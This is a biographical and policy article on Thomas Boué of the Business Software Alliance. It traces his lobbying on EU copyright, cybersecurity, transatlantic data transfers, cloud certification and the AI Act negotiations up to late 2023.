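# Thomas Boué: career and EU policy work at the Business Software Alliance

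## Education, early career and the post at BSA

Thomas Boué is a French lobbyist in Brussels who directs policy for the Business Software Alliance (BSA) in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). BSA is a trade association of companies that make software and cloud services for businesses and public bodies. Boué joined it in May 2009 and has since worked on EU rules for copyright, cybersecurity, privacy and data transfers, and more recently on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

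The Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the organisers of events where Boué speaks have published several short biographies of him. These share much of their wording, agree on his employers and give hardly any dates. BSA's May 2024 staff profile, *Thomas Boué*, is the fullest account in his own words.

### Education and first posts

Boué comes from Lens, in northern France, and earned a law degree at the University of Lille II. He also completed a trilingual course in French, English, German and European law at Lille II, Warwick in the United Kingdom and Saarland in Germany. He holds a Master of Business Administration from the Europa-Institut in Saarbrücken.

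The biographies describe the same trilingual course but differ on whether to call it a master's degree. In the staff profile, Boué calls it a master's in European law. The Business Software Alliance's official biography, *Thomas Boué*, gives its formal name, Certificate of Integrated Legal Studies, and adds in brackets that it was a "trilateral and trilingual Master's degree". Two event organisers, the software company Atlassian (*Thomas Boué*) and the Brussels data protection conference CPDP (*Thomas Boué*), list the certificate without calling it a master's.

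The earliest post listed in these biographies was at the EU office of the Paris Chamber of Commerce and Industry. He lobbied the EU institutions on trade, education and labour, and ran seminars on EU affairs for small and medium-sized firms. He then moved to the consultancy Weber Shandwick. By his own account he spent almost five years in consultancy before May 2009, so he must have started there around mid-2004. His clients were technology and telecoms companies, including European and American telecoms operators. He also ran a coalition of the reprographic (copying and printing) industry.

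The coalition was probably the closest preparation for the post at BSA. A consultant usually argues one client's case at a time, but whoever runs a coalition has to find a position that competing companies will all endorse, as a trade association does permanently.

### Titles and outside appointments since 2009

Boué's title at BSA has changed at least twice, though the available documents date the changes only roughly. He was "director of policy – EMEA" in the Business Software Alliance's press release *The Software Alliance Warns of Patchy Road Ahead on Cybersecurity Directive* (June 2015). The UK government listed him as Director General of Policy for the region in January 2022, and his staff profile still used that title in May 2024. By June 2026, BSA's website listed him as Vice President and Director General.

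Boué's policy areas changed more than his job title. He says that he spent much of his time on intellectual property at first, then moved to privacy, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and that he feels he has had "six or seven different careers" in the same job. BSA's biography of him still lists security and privacy first and gives cloud computing as its example of a new area, while Atlassian's lists artificial intelligence governance first, followed by cloud policy, cybersecurity, privacy, cross-border data transfers and digital trade.

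The January 2022 listing came from Boué's appointment to a UK government advisory group. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom wanted its own arrangements for sending personal data abroad, so the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport convened 20 specialists from universities, law firms, civil society and industry, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mastercard. The government announced the group in *Global data experts fire up government's plans to promote free flow* (2022) on 25 January 2022, the day of its first meeting. The group was to meet quarterly and advise on new legal tools for transfers and on "adequacy" partnerships, under which one country accepts another's data protection standards as good enough for data to flow freely.

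Boué was a member of the International Data Transfers Expert Council at its launch, and *International Data Transfers Expert Council (closed)*, the government's page on the group, includes him in the final membership list. The council published a report in November 2023, and the government closed the council on 18 March 2025. The council was meant to give independent advice, but the launch and final lists both identify Boué by his employer, and he lobbies for BSA's members on subjects that include cross-border data transfer.

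### What BSA is

Six American software companies founded BSA in 1988. The Boston Globe's *Business Firms Unite* (14 October 1988) names them as Aldus, Ashton-Tate, Autodesk, Lotus, Microsoft and WordPerfect, and calls the new body the Business Software Association. The founders wanted to fight software piracy abroad, strengthen intellectual property protection and reduce trade barriers.

Piracy, the copying or use of software without a licence, dominated BSA's early decades. By 1999 BSA ran more than 50 telephone hotlines worldwide for reporting unlicensed software and pursued credible tips on its members' behalf, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Protect Your Business From Liability for Software Piracy*. The article also cited an estimate, from a study BSA commissioned with another industry body, that as many as four in ten applications then in use were pirated. Piracy was still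 the theme of *Testimony of Robert Holleyman* (2005), which BSA's president gave to a US Senate subcommittee on intellectual property. He said BSA's members accounted for about 90 per cent of the office productivity software in use, both in the United States and worldwide.

This was the BSA that Boué joined four years later, which is why copyright took up so much of his early time there. BSA dropped "Business" from its name in 2012 and for some years styled itself "BSA | The Software Alliance", before returning to the older name. In the description CPDP publishes, BSA still promotes licence compliance and warns of the risks of unlicensed software, but it puts artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, cloud and quantum computing first.

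A recent Business Software Alliance submission to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists 42 members. Microsoft and Autodesk remain from the founding six. The list also includes Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday, and European companies such as SAP, Dassault Systèmes and Amadeus. Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon are not on it, so BSA does not represent all of "Big Tech".

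BSA's membership has also moved towards companies that build AI models. The announcement *OpenAI Joins BSA as Global Member* welcomed the maker of ChatGPT and listed the model developer Cohere among the other companies that had joined within the previous year. *BSA Continues Growth With New Members* welcomed Amadeus, Avalara, Cohesity, PTC and Veeam, and senior lawyers from the last four also joined BSA's board. Boué therefore speaks for companies that develop large AI models and for others that mainly build products on top of them, and the two groups do not always want the same thing from a law that divides duties between them.

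The clearest public figures on BSA's funding come from the German parliament's register of lobbyists. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), as it stood on 31 March 2026, lists 48 members in June 2024 and about €24.1 million in membership fees for the year to September 2025. BSA declares no other main source of funding. Microsoft was the only member that paid more than a tenth of the fees, or more than €2.4 million, which is relevant to the accusation, raised over the AI Act, that BSA speaks for Microsoft. The entry does not give Microsoft's exact fee or the amount paid by any other member.

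### How an EU law is made, and where an association can act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost every EU law. It usually holds a public consultation first, which any company or association may answer. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. In Parliament, a member of the committee in charge, called the rapporteur, steers the text, and other members propose amendments. In the Council, civil servants from the member states work through the draft until their governments reach a common position. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, to agree on a final text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. A regulation applies directly across the EU, while a directive requires each state to write its own law. The Commission may follow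 up either with guidelines or detailed secondary rules. An association can answer the consultation, meet the officials drafting the law, suggest amendments to members of Parliament, and brief national ministries. It has no seat in the trilogues, so during them it relies on its contacts with the negotiators and on public statements. Once the law is in force, it can press for guidance that suits its members.

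In a June 2015 BSA press release, Boué urged negotiators about to meet in trilogue on the NIS Directive, the EU's first general cybersecurity law, to be careful about which internet services they brought within its scope. The Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Clear and Practical Guidance on EU AI Transparency Rules* (2025) accompanied its reply to a Commission consultation on how to apply an article of the AI Act that was already law. Alice Stradi, a senior manager on Boué's regional policy team, spoke for BSA on that occasion instead of Boué.

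National capitals matter because the governments that sit in the Council can change an EU law before it passes. BSA's German register entry, for example, lists two EU measures, the AI Act and a European certification scheme for cloud security. BSA reported spending between €130,000 and €140,000 on lobbying in Germany in the year to September 2025, with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. The entry lists Boué as one of three people who lobby directly, along with BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, and its vice president for policy, Aaron Cooper. In the March 2023 version (Bundestag, 2023), he was the only employee in that category.

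For Brussels, the equivalent source is the Transparency Register, which Parliament, the Council and the Commission run together. Organisations report their clients or members, subjects, staff and spending themselves, and the yearly spending total doesn't show how much went on any one law. Registration is formally voluntary, but the institutions require it for some kinds of access, including meetings with senior decision-makers. According to the EU Transparency Register's guidelines, the contents are public, and earlier declarations stay available on the EU's open data portal. Euronews (2025) reported that early in 2025 the Commission began to publish minutes of lobbyists' meetings with senior officials and extended its disclosure rules from about 400 officials to around 1,500. How useful this proves will depend on how much the minutes contain.

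BSA declared €500,000 in lobbying spending in Brussels in 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech sector spends nearly 100m a year lobbying the EU*. This was the same as the association DOT Europe and well below DigitalEurope's €1.25 million. The figures came from *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It put the sector's total at €97 million a year or more, with ten companies accounting for almost a third. Two of the ten, Microsoft and IBM, are BSA members with their own lobbying budgets, so BSA's €500,000 came on top of what its members spent and gives little idea of their combined spending.

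That figure is also five years old, and other lobbying budgets have grown since. LobbyControl, a German transparency group, found in *Big Business Spends More on Lobbying Than Ever* (2026) that the largest technology companies and associations now declare a combined €73 million a year, more than any other sector. It also found that the number of organisations with EU lobbying budgets of at least €1 million, twice BSA's 2021 budget, had risen by 39 since 2020.

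### Running the Brussels office

Boué heads the Brussels office and recruits for it. He says he looks for curiosity, motivation and eagerness to learn before expertise, because "one can teach anyone almost anything of substance". That makes sense because the subjects he and his office work on have changed often.

Boué says he finds it hard to delegate. As the team and its list of issues grew, his mentor, Emery Simon, told him to stop trying to master every detail and to know enough about each subject to represent BSA's views accurately in any situation. Boué says he still reminds himself of this every day. The advice fits the job of a regional head fairly well, since he answers for BSA's position on every file, while colleagues know particular files better and often speak about them in public. Two of them, Matteo Quattrocchi and Hadrien Valembois, made many of BSA's statements on the AI Act.

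He has also written posts for the Business Software Alliance's blog on the Commission's strategies for artificial intelligence, the overlap between the EU's digital rules, and what a new German government should do to modernise its digital services. His author page there also lists an article on software's contribution to the European economy, which first appeared on the news site EurActiv in November 2016.

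## Copyright, cybersecurity and data laws, 2009 to 2024

### Software licensing

By his own account, Boué spent much of his early time at BSA on intellectual property. EU law protects computer programs by copyright, so a company that runs more copies than it has paid for breaks the law, even if it bought the first one legally. In a May 2016 statement, Boué tied this concern to cybersecurity.

In BSA's 2016 press release *Unlicensed Software Could Undermine the Objectives of the Upcoming NIS Directive*, Boué said that many European businesses were "playing with fire". The release announced a survey of consumers, IT managers and business computer users, which put the unlicensed share of software on EU computers at 29 per cent in 2015. BSA also reported "a strong link" between unlicensed software and cyberattacks. Boué said that under-licensing cost software companies revenue and left many businesses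 paying for the consequences of attacks. He wanted companies to track the programs they run and the licences they hold (software asset management).

This reasoning works better for pirated software than for under-licensing. Pirated copies can carry malicious code and may miss security updates. But a company that pays for 100 copies of a program and installs 120 is running the same genuine software on every machine, and it is hard to see how the 20 missing licences would let an attacker in. Companies that lose track of their licences may also be slow to install updates, so the two problems could be correlated without one causing the other. Negotiators had already agreed the text of the NIS Directive by then, and it contains no duty to check licences.

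### The NIS Directive

Before the network and information security (NIS) directive, EU law required telecoms companies, but not most other industries, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) was meant to extend such duties to the networks "underpinning the functioning of our societies and economies". According to a summary by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), the draft would require "market operators" and public administrations to manage risks and report major incidents affecting their core services.

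Most of the argument was about who counted as a market operator. The draft included operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and transport. It also included e-commerce platforms, payment gateways, social networks, search engines, cloud services and app stores, which negotiators came to call "internet enablers". The Commission's reason for including them was that other online services depend on them and fail when they do. The draft did not cover software developers as such, so it affected BSA's members mainly as sellers of cloud services.

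Boué argued for a narrower law in a November 2014 article for the news site EurActiv. He wrote that Europe was unevenly prepared for cyberattacks and that the EU should start with its most critical infrastructure. According to Out-Law News (2014), he said the directive should begin with transport, energy and banking, where disruption would do most damage to security and public safety, and should build on those sectors' existing regulation. He said it should leave out "information society services", the EU's term for most online services, including cloud services sold between businesses.

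His main reason was that regulators would receive two reports of the same incident. If a cloud service running a railway's timetable system failed, a law covering only the railway would produce one report, from the company that knew which trains had stopped. Covering the cloud supplier too would add a second report, from a company that might not know what the railway used the service for. Boué argued that only one of the two companies would clearly and completely understand the effect on the critical service.

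This is a fair point for a single customer, but it is weaker when one cloud supplier serves hundreds. The operator's and supplier's reports would overlap, but the railway knows which trains stopped and may not know why the service failed or who else lost it. A regulator trying to contain a wider outage needs that information from the supplier. Excluding suppliers would also make operators rely on their contracts to find out what had gone wrong.

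Parliament had already voted in March 2014 to take internet enablers out of the draft, so Boué's article defended Parliament's position against the Commission and the governments that wanted a wider law.

#### The 2015 Dashboard

Boué's article had promised a BSA report on the differences between member states. The report appeared in March 2015 as the *EU Cybersecurity Dashboard*, while the governments were still working out their position in the Council. BSA checked the laws and policies of all 28 member states against 25 criteria, grouped under five themes: legal foundations, operational bodies such as emergency response teams, partnerships between government and business, plans for particular sectors, and education. It gave each country a "yes", "no", "partial" or "not applicable" on each criterion, with no overall score or ranking.

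BSA reported that nineteen countries had a national cybersecurity strategy and eight did not. More than half had not yet worked out which of their assets most needed protection. Only Austria, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had an established framework for public-private partnerships on cybersecurity. BSA also reported that most governments were reluctant to make companies report incidents, and that many preferred formal or informal cooperation.

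BSA acknowledged that its research relied on public documents up to 1 January 2015 and did not include interviews with national agencies. The research therefore recorded what governments had published more than how well they would handle an attack. BSA also chose the criteria, and cooperation with industry was one of the five themes. The findings are good evidence that national rules differed, which supports the case for a common EU law. They give much less support to Boué's view of what that law should cover, because differences between German and Greek policy, for example, have no bearing on whether cloud suppliers should report their failures.

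Boué nevertheless used the report for both purposes. In *Closing the Gaps in EU Cybersecurity*, a BSA blog post he signed that week, he described the "unhelpful patchwork" of national laws and warned that going beyond critical infrastructure would undermine the directive's aim. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the directive through Parliament, had joined BSA at the launch and taken a similar view, saying that the law should start with critical infrastructure. The post also listed policies that Boué thought governments wrongly justified in the name of cybersecurity, including national technical standards, rules that keep data inside a country, and preferences for domestic suppliers. Several of these came up again in the later dispute over cloud certification.

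#### From exclusion to lighter rules

By the end of June 2015, Boué was no longer asking negotiators to leave internet enablers out. In a Business Software Alliance statement before a trilogue meeting, he offered to work with Luxembourg, which was about to take over the Council's presidency, on including them "in those contexts where they are truly critical". The Council wanted some of these services covered, so he had probably concluded that he could not get them fully excluded.

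He also objected that the draft was still "not a functional piece of legislation", because it provided only for minimum harmonisation, in which EU law sets a floor and each country may add stricter rules. A cloud company selling across Europe could then face 28 sets of requirements. Schwab had called for "comprehensive minimum harmonization" at the March launch, and Boué had quoted him without objecting. Schwab was BSA's ally, but they apparently disagreed on how much freedom the law should leave to national governments.

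Negotiators reached a deal in December 2015 and the final text followed in July 2016, as per Concordiam's *Protecting Europe’s Critical Infrastructure* recounts. The directive covers three kinds of digital service: online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. App stores count as online marketplaces, but social networks and payment gateways, which the Commission had also listed as enablers, fall outside the law. Cloud suppliers therefore came within the law, against Boué's original request, but on easier terms than energy companies or banks:

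- Authorities could act against a digital service provider only after receiving evidence that it had broken the rules. They could check operators of essential services without waiting for such evidence.
- A provider had to report an incident only if it had a substantial impact on its service, and only if the provider had the information needed to judge that impact.
- Member states could not generally add security or reporting duties of their own for digital service providers, and each provider answered mainly to the country where it had its main base in the EU.
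- Small and micro-enterprises were exempt.

The ban on extra national duties gave cloud suppliers much of the uniformity Boué had asked for in June 2015. It did not cover operators of essential services, for whom the directive remained a minimum standard. These operators had to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures. In *Beyond “Complacency and Panic”*, a study that concentrates on air transport, Michels and Walden argue that deciding which measures meet that test inevitably involves subjective judgement. National authorities could therefore apply the same wording differently.

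The directive still allowed for the double reporting that Boué had opposed. If a failure at a cloud supplier disrupted an essential service, the operator had to report the effect on that service, and the supplier also had to report the failure if it was serious enough for the supplier's own service as a whole. This was close to the result Boué had warned about in 2014, although the directive did leave it to the operator to judge the damage to the essential service, such as a railway or a bank. Complaints about double reporting continued after the directive was no longer in force, and the Commission proposed a single channel for incident reports in its Digital Omnibus of 2025.

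When Parliament adopted the directive on 6 July 2016, Boué called it "a balanced and robust text" in a BSA (2016) statement and congratulated the lawmakers. He also urged them to concentrate on power, water and transport when they put it into practice, the same priority he had set out two years earlier. The EU dropped the lighter regime in December 2022, when it adopted a replacement directive, NIS2. The new directive lists cloud computing among its highly critical sectors, alongside energy, transport and banking, and gives authorities much stronger powers over large suppliers.

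### Sending personal data to the United States

The best-documented part of Boué's privacy work concerns transfers of personal data across the Atlantic. EU law allows a company to send such data abroad only if it keeps a level of protection close to the European one. For years many American companies relied on Safe Harbor, an arrangement under which they declared that they would follow EU rules and the US Federal Trade Commission could punish them if they didn't. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. BSA (2015) called the ruling very disappointing, in a statement from Washington that named no speaker.

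The Commission presented a successor, Privacy Shield, in February 2016. Two months later the EU's national data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, gave their opinion on the draft. *U.S. Business Concerned Over E.U. Panel Rejecting Data Privacy Accord* (Lemos, 2016) reports that they found it better than Safe Harbor but too complex, and that they said American assurances did not rule out "massive and indiscriminate collection" of Europeans' data. Boué replied that companies needed certainty so that they "know what they can and cannot do".

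Boué's reply did not really answer the objection. The authorities were asking whether US intelligence agencies would respect Europeans' rights, and he was describing what businesses needed in the meantime. The two concerns were connected, because a court could strike down an agreement that failed to protect those rights, as had happened with Safe Harbor, and companies would lose their certainty again.

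Boué was more optimistic. When the member states approved the agreement in July 2016, he predicted "a new era of stability" in BSA's *Privacy Shield Ushers in a New Era of Transatlantic Data Flows* (2016). He also pointed to BSA's support for changes to American law, including the Judicial Redress Act, which extended some US privacy protections to citizens of designated foreign countries. Later that month the data protection authorities gave another opinion, and he replied in a BSA (2016) statement that Privacy Shield already offered strong protection and that the two sides could improve it at each annual review. This reply was more direct, but it relied on future reviews to settle problems the authorities had already identified. He still supported the agreement in a BSA (2017) statement before the first review, and in a BSA (2019) statement he congratulated both sides on their preparations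 for the third.

Boué had predicted that Privacy Shield would bring stability, but the Court of Justice struck it down after four years, on 16 July 2020, in the case known as Schrems II. According to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Highest Court Strikes Down Privacy Shield*, the court held that the agreement did not adequately account for US laws that give public authorities access to transferred data. The data protection authorities had raised much the same problem in 2016.

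BSA did better on the other question in the case, which was whether companies could transfer data under standard contractual clauses. In these clauses, written by the Commission, the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. BSA had argued for the clauses, and the court upheld them. Inside Privacy reported that the judgment reflected key aspects of BSA's arguments, but its publisher, the law firm Covington, represented BSA in the case.

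In the BSA (2020) response to the ruling, Boué said that more than 5,300 companies had lost Privacy Shield, 70 per cent of them small or medium-sized. They would now have to find other ways to process payroll, send emails or store documents on cloud servers. By BSA's own figures, however, 90 per cent of companies that transferred data internationally used the standard clauses, so the court had kept the tool that mattered more to most companies. But it had made the clauses harder to use, because companies now had to assess each transfer and add further safeguards where the destination country's law put the data at risk.

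The Commission published new draft clauses that November, as reported in Agence Europe's *Privacy, Commission submits a draft of new standard contractual clauses*, and gave the public four weeks to comment. On the last day, Boué welcomed them in a statement from BSA (2020) and singled out the idea of adding safeguards "on a case-by-case basis". In a separate submission to the European Data Protection Board, BSA (2020) stressed that the court had called for this kind of assessment. This approach suits large cloud companies because they can argue that a particular transfer carries little risk even where the destination country's laws are a problem in general. The final clauses of June 2021 tell companies to consider both the specific circumstances of a transfer and the laws and practices of the country receiving the data. A third transatlantic agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, replaced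 Privacy Shield in July 2023.

### The Data Act

The Data Act, which the Commission proposed in February 2022, deals mainly with data from machines and connected products. Bruegel's *How to fix the European Union’s proposed Data Act* explains that a manufacturer can design a machine so that only the manufacturer can access the data it generates, and then use that monopoly to sell services to the machine's owner. To address this, the act gives users a right to the data. It also makes it easier for customers to switch cloud suppliers, which affects BSA's members more directly.

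Boué responded on the day of the proposal, calling it "an important recognition of the need for a fair data economy" that would "require fine-tuning" (BSA, 2022). He stressed that companies had to be able to share data across borders as well as within the EU. SMEunited (2022), which represents small businesses and crafts, was much more positive. It said that the act would guarantee small firms access to data and that the Commission had held out against strong opposition from large companies.

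The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. Its rules on switching providers are among its most important provisions, according to *The impact of the EU Data Act on data processing services agreements* (2025), an analysis by the law firm BCLP. Suppliers may still sell fixed-term contracts, but they must let customers switch. The rules cover rented computing power, development platforms and finished software used online, so they apply to most of what BSA's members sell in the cloud.

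### Cloud certification

The dispute over cloud certification went further, raising the question of whether American companies could compete for some European customers at all. Work on a European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS) began in December 2019. The scheme would let suppliers prove, at several levels of strictness, that their services are secure. It is designed to be voluntary, but a certificate would matter a good deal if public bodies and other cautious customers started to ask for one.

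Some drafts also contained "sovereignty requirements", meant to keep European data out of reach of foreign governments. *Oceans Apart* (Propp, 2023) found that a draft leaked in May 2023 could force suppliers to keep data inside the EU to get a high level of certification, and would in effect exclude companies headquartered elsewhere from part of the scheme. That month, BSA signed an industry letter that called the restrictions "politically motivated" and said they did nothing for security (Fortnam, 2023, *BSA Warns of Sovereignty Requirement in Draft EU Cloud Cybersecurity Regulation*).

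In April 2024, after a new draft had dropped the sovereignty requirements, Boué told the German news service Tagesspiegel Background that customers could now compare suppliers "from a purely technical cybersecurity perspective", according to Kulbatzki (2024), in *BSA Welcomes Latest Draft of EUCS*. He also announced that several industries would send a letter through a coalition called the Global Data Alliance, asking the national certification authorities to finish quickly and the Commission to go ahead without those requirements.

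European cloud suppliers and some of their customers took the opposite view in a joint statement the same month (Global Security Mag, *EUCS*, 2024). They wanted the requirements to apply only at the highest certification level, to protect the most sensitive European data from unlawful access, and noted that certification would be voluntary.

The two sides disagree about what counts as security. Boué's "purely technical" test covers matters such as encryption, access controls and recovery after a failure, which an American supplier can handle as well as a European one. But US law can oblige an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe, and technical measures remove that risk only if the company cannot read the data. Supporters of sovereignty requirements consider this a security problem, and Schrems II shows that their worry about access by US authorities is more than a pretext.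 They also have a commercial interest, since the requirements would remove some of their strongest competitors, just as BSA's members would gain from a scheme without the requirements.

Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025) accept part of each case in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, writing that the requirements are intended to make cloud services more secure but could make it harder for European customers to use suppliers from outside the EU. They found the talks still deadlocked in April 2025, a year after Boué had called for a quick decision. EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, reported in November that the scheme still divided the member states, mainly over how to treat American suppliers.

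## The AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2024

In the dispute over the NIS Directive, Boué had argued that the law should bind the operators of critical services but not the cloud companies that supply them. BSA took a similar position on the AI Act, where the suppliers were the developers of AI models. Boué gave BSA's first response to the act. After that, his colleague Matteo Quattrocchi usually spoke for BSA, and the joint papers it published with other associations named no spokesperson.

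### How the act sorts AI by risk

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, gives examples for each of its four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk, which the act bans. One example is social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal data.
- High risk, which covers uses in areas such as education, employment, justice and immigration. These systems must pass a "conformity assessment" before they go on sale.
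- Limited risk, such as chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is transparency.
- Minimal risk, such as spam filters and video games, for which there are only voluntary codes of conduct.

The AI Act sets by far the most requirements for high-risk systems. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act*, a think tank's guide to the law, lists duties on risk management, data governance, record keeping, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer", a company that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

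The share of systems that would count as high-risk was uncertain. Schyns gives an estimate of 10 to 15 per cent, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* cites research that put the figure as high as 58 per cent under the original definition. This uncertainty helps explain why BSA repeatedly asked for a clearer definition.

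The design suits a product with one purpose better than it suits a large language model, which has no particular application when it goes on sale. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* describes the act as essentially a product safety law and points out that such laws work when someone can assess the risks of a particular application.

### Boué's welcome and the 2022 letter

In a statement from BSA (2021) on the day of the proposal, Boué called the focus on high-risk uses "a sound approach and one that BSA has consistently advocated for". He urged the EU to work with international partners to avoid "drafting legislation in isolation", and wanted companies and civil society to help draft and implement the rules. He called trust in AI "a shared responsibility" of governments, companies and civil society. He did not say how the law should divide duties among companies, which became BSA's main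 concern.

He had little reason to raise it then, because the Commission's draft had no rules on general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". The Council introduced the term in its first compromise text, in November 2021. In 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed duties for providers of general-purpose systems. These were lighter than the high-risk duties, and providers would check their own compliance. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act.

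On 27 September 2022, BSA led ten associations in asking the EU institutions to reject the proposals. The release from BSA (2022) names no speaker. It gives four reasons, arguing that including general-purpose AI would:

- undo the risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how risky a use is;
- burden AI that carries little risk with "virtually impossible" duties, some of them retroactive;
- do serious harm to European open-source projects;
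- slow down innovation and the adoption of AI and other digital technology.

The appeal to the risk-based approach was a serious point of principle, since the Commission had started from the same idea. The other three reasons were predictions about costs, and they depended on which duties lawmakers chose. "Virtually impossible" might describe applying all the high-risk duties to every general-purpose system, but the French proposal was already milder.

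Quattrocchi made the case more moderately on the same day, telling Tech Monitor that duties should go to "the entities best placed to mitigate challenges and concerns" (Morrison 2022, *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*).

### The argument from use

BSA's case, together with the similar one its member Microsoft was making, comes down to four steps:

1. The risk of an AI system comes from what people use it for.
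2. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all the uses that customers will find for it.
3. Without a known purpose, the developer cannot carry out the high-risk duties. Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council in autumn 2022 that there was "no way of being able to comply".
4. The duties therefore belong to the company that puts the model to a high-risk use.

Suppose a large developer trains a language model, and a small software firm adapts it to rank job applications and sells the tool to employers. The small firm knows what the tool is for and chose the data for adapting the model. It can also test the tool on sample CVs and tell employers when a person should check the results. The developer can do none of this for a tool it has never heard of, and other customers may be using the same model to draft emails. The argument works well up to this point.

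If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the firm can discover this by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Finding the cause is harder, because the bias may come from past hiring decisions that the firm used to adapt the model, or from the developer's training text, which the firm cannot inspect.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, made this objection in detail in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. It argued that firms building on someone else's model would have no access to the source data and could not complete the technical documentation, ensure that the model was accurate and robust, or guarantee that its developer had managed risk and quality properly. The draft act required all of this for high-risk systems, so small firms would depend on the developer's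 good faith to comply with the law.

Placing the burden on application developers would also make many companies repeat the same work. A handful of companies develop the leading models and hundreds of smaller ones build on them, so a flaw in one model reaches many products. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, calls such a model a "single failure point" and argues that placing the burden on application developers gives model developers little incentive to build in safety controls.

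The small firm is less helpless than the critics suggest, since it can adapt the model further, filter its output or change supplier. But none of these repairs the original model, so every other customer has to find the same flaw again. BSA's side also overstates the developer's ignorance. A developer can document its training data, test for common biases and tell customers what the model does badly without knowing about every hiring tool, and recruitment is a foreseeable use.

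Both sides started from much the same principle. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* also called for duties to go to those "best placed to meet them", but it included both the original developers and the companies adapting their models for high-risk uses. The two sides disagreed about which companies could meet which duties. In the hiring example, the sensible answer is for the developer to document and test the model and for the firm to test the finished tool. BSA's members included both kinds of company.

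### The Council's position and the charge about Microsoft

The Council reached a political agreement on its position on 18 November 2022. In a Business Software Alliance statement that day, Quattrocchi asked for a clearer definition of high-risk AI and called the inclusion of general-purpose AI "more problematic". He said that applying high-risk duties to systems with many low-risk uses would hold back AI in Europe.

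BSA got a delay instead of the exclusion it wanted. The Council said some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out which ones after a consultation and an impact assessment. Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half. The delay is weak evidence of BSA's own influence, because others had lobbied too. The US government warned the Czech presidency in September 2022 that the duties would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, and Google and Microsoft lobbied separately.

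In the February 2023 report for Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns presents BSA's September letter as an example of large technology companies working through affiliates. Schyns writes that Microsoft created BSA in 1988 and that others had previously accused BSA of acting for Microsoft and of targeting small firms to back Big Tech's cause. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some firms in his network to sign the letter. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms or start-ups.

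Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it says they have no voting rights. It replied that it forms its positions "in consultation with our startup association members" and that the proposed duties would cover many European start-ups as well as Big Tech.

BSA replied that general-purpose AI was "used mainly in low-risk cases" and that the duties would harm users and developers of every size, some of whom would face technical requirements they could not meet. In the reply as Schyns reports it, BSA did not address the charge about Microsoft.

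Parts of that charge are weak. Microsoft was one of six founders, so it did not create BSA alone. BSA publicly announced that it had led the letter and linked to the list of signatories, so "covert", Schyns's word for this kind of lobbying, describes the letter itself poorly. The word comes from a complaint by three members of the European Parliament about other groups' lobbying on a different law. Toffaletti's account is more damaging, because it suggests that large companies were recruiting small ones to a cause that might cost the small ones money. But he spoke of "Big Tech" and, in Schyns's account, did not say which company had made the approach or whether BSA knew.

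By mid-January 2023, members of Parliament had recorded 1,012 lobbying meetings on AI. Google had 28 and Microsoft 14, while BSA was not among the ten most frequent visitors. These figures are incomplete, because most members did not have to report their meetings and national diplomats in the Council did not have to report any.

### The final negotiations

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and general-purpose AI became one of the main subjects of the negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) recounts that in March 2023 the two members steering the act through Parliament proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament's narrower final position, in June, created duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but did not automatically class them as high-risk.

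BSA published its own position paper on 20 September 2023. It wanted a "precise and feasible" definition of high-risk uses (Agence Europe, *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions*, 2023) and a definition of AI "in line with other global partners" (Clasen and Tar, *BSA Releases Position Paper on EU AI Act in Advance of Trilogues*, 2023). The latter followed Boué's request of April 2021. On 29 September 2023, BSA joined about 15 associations in asking negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

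In October the negotiators considered stricter rules for the most capable models. The talks stalled on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, as Bareis (2023) describes.

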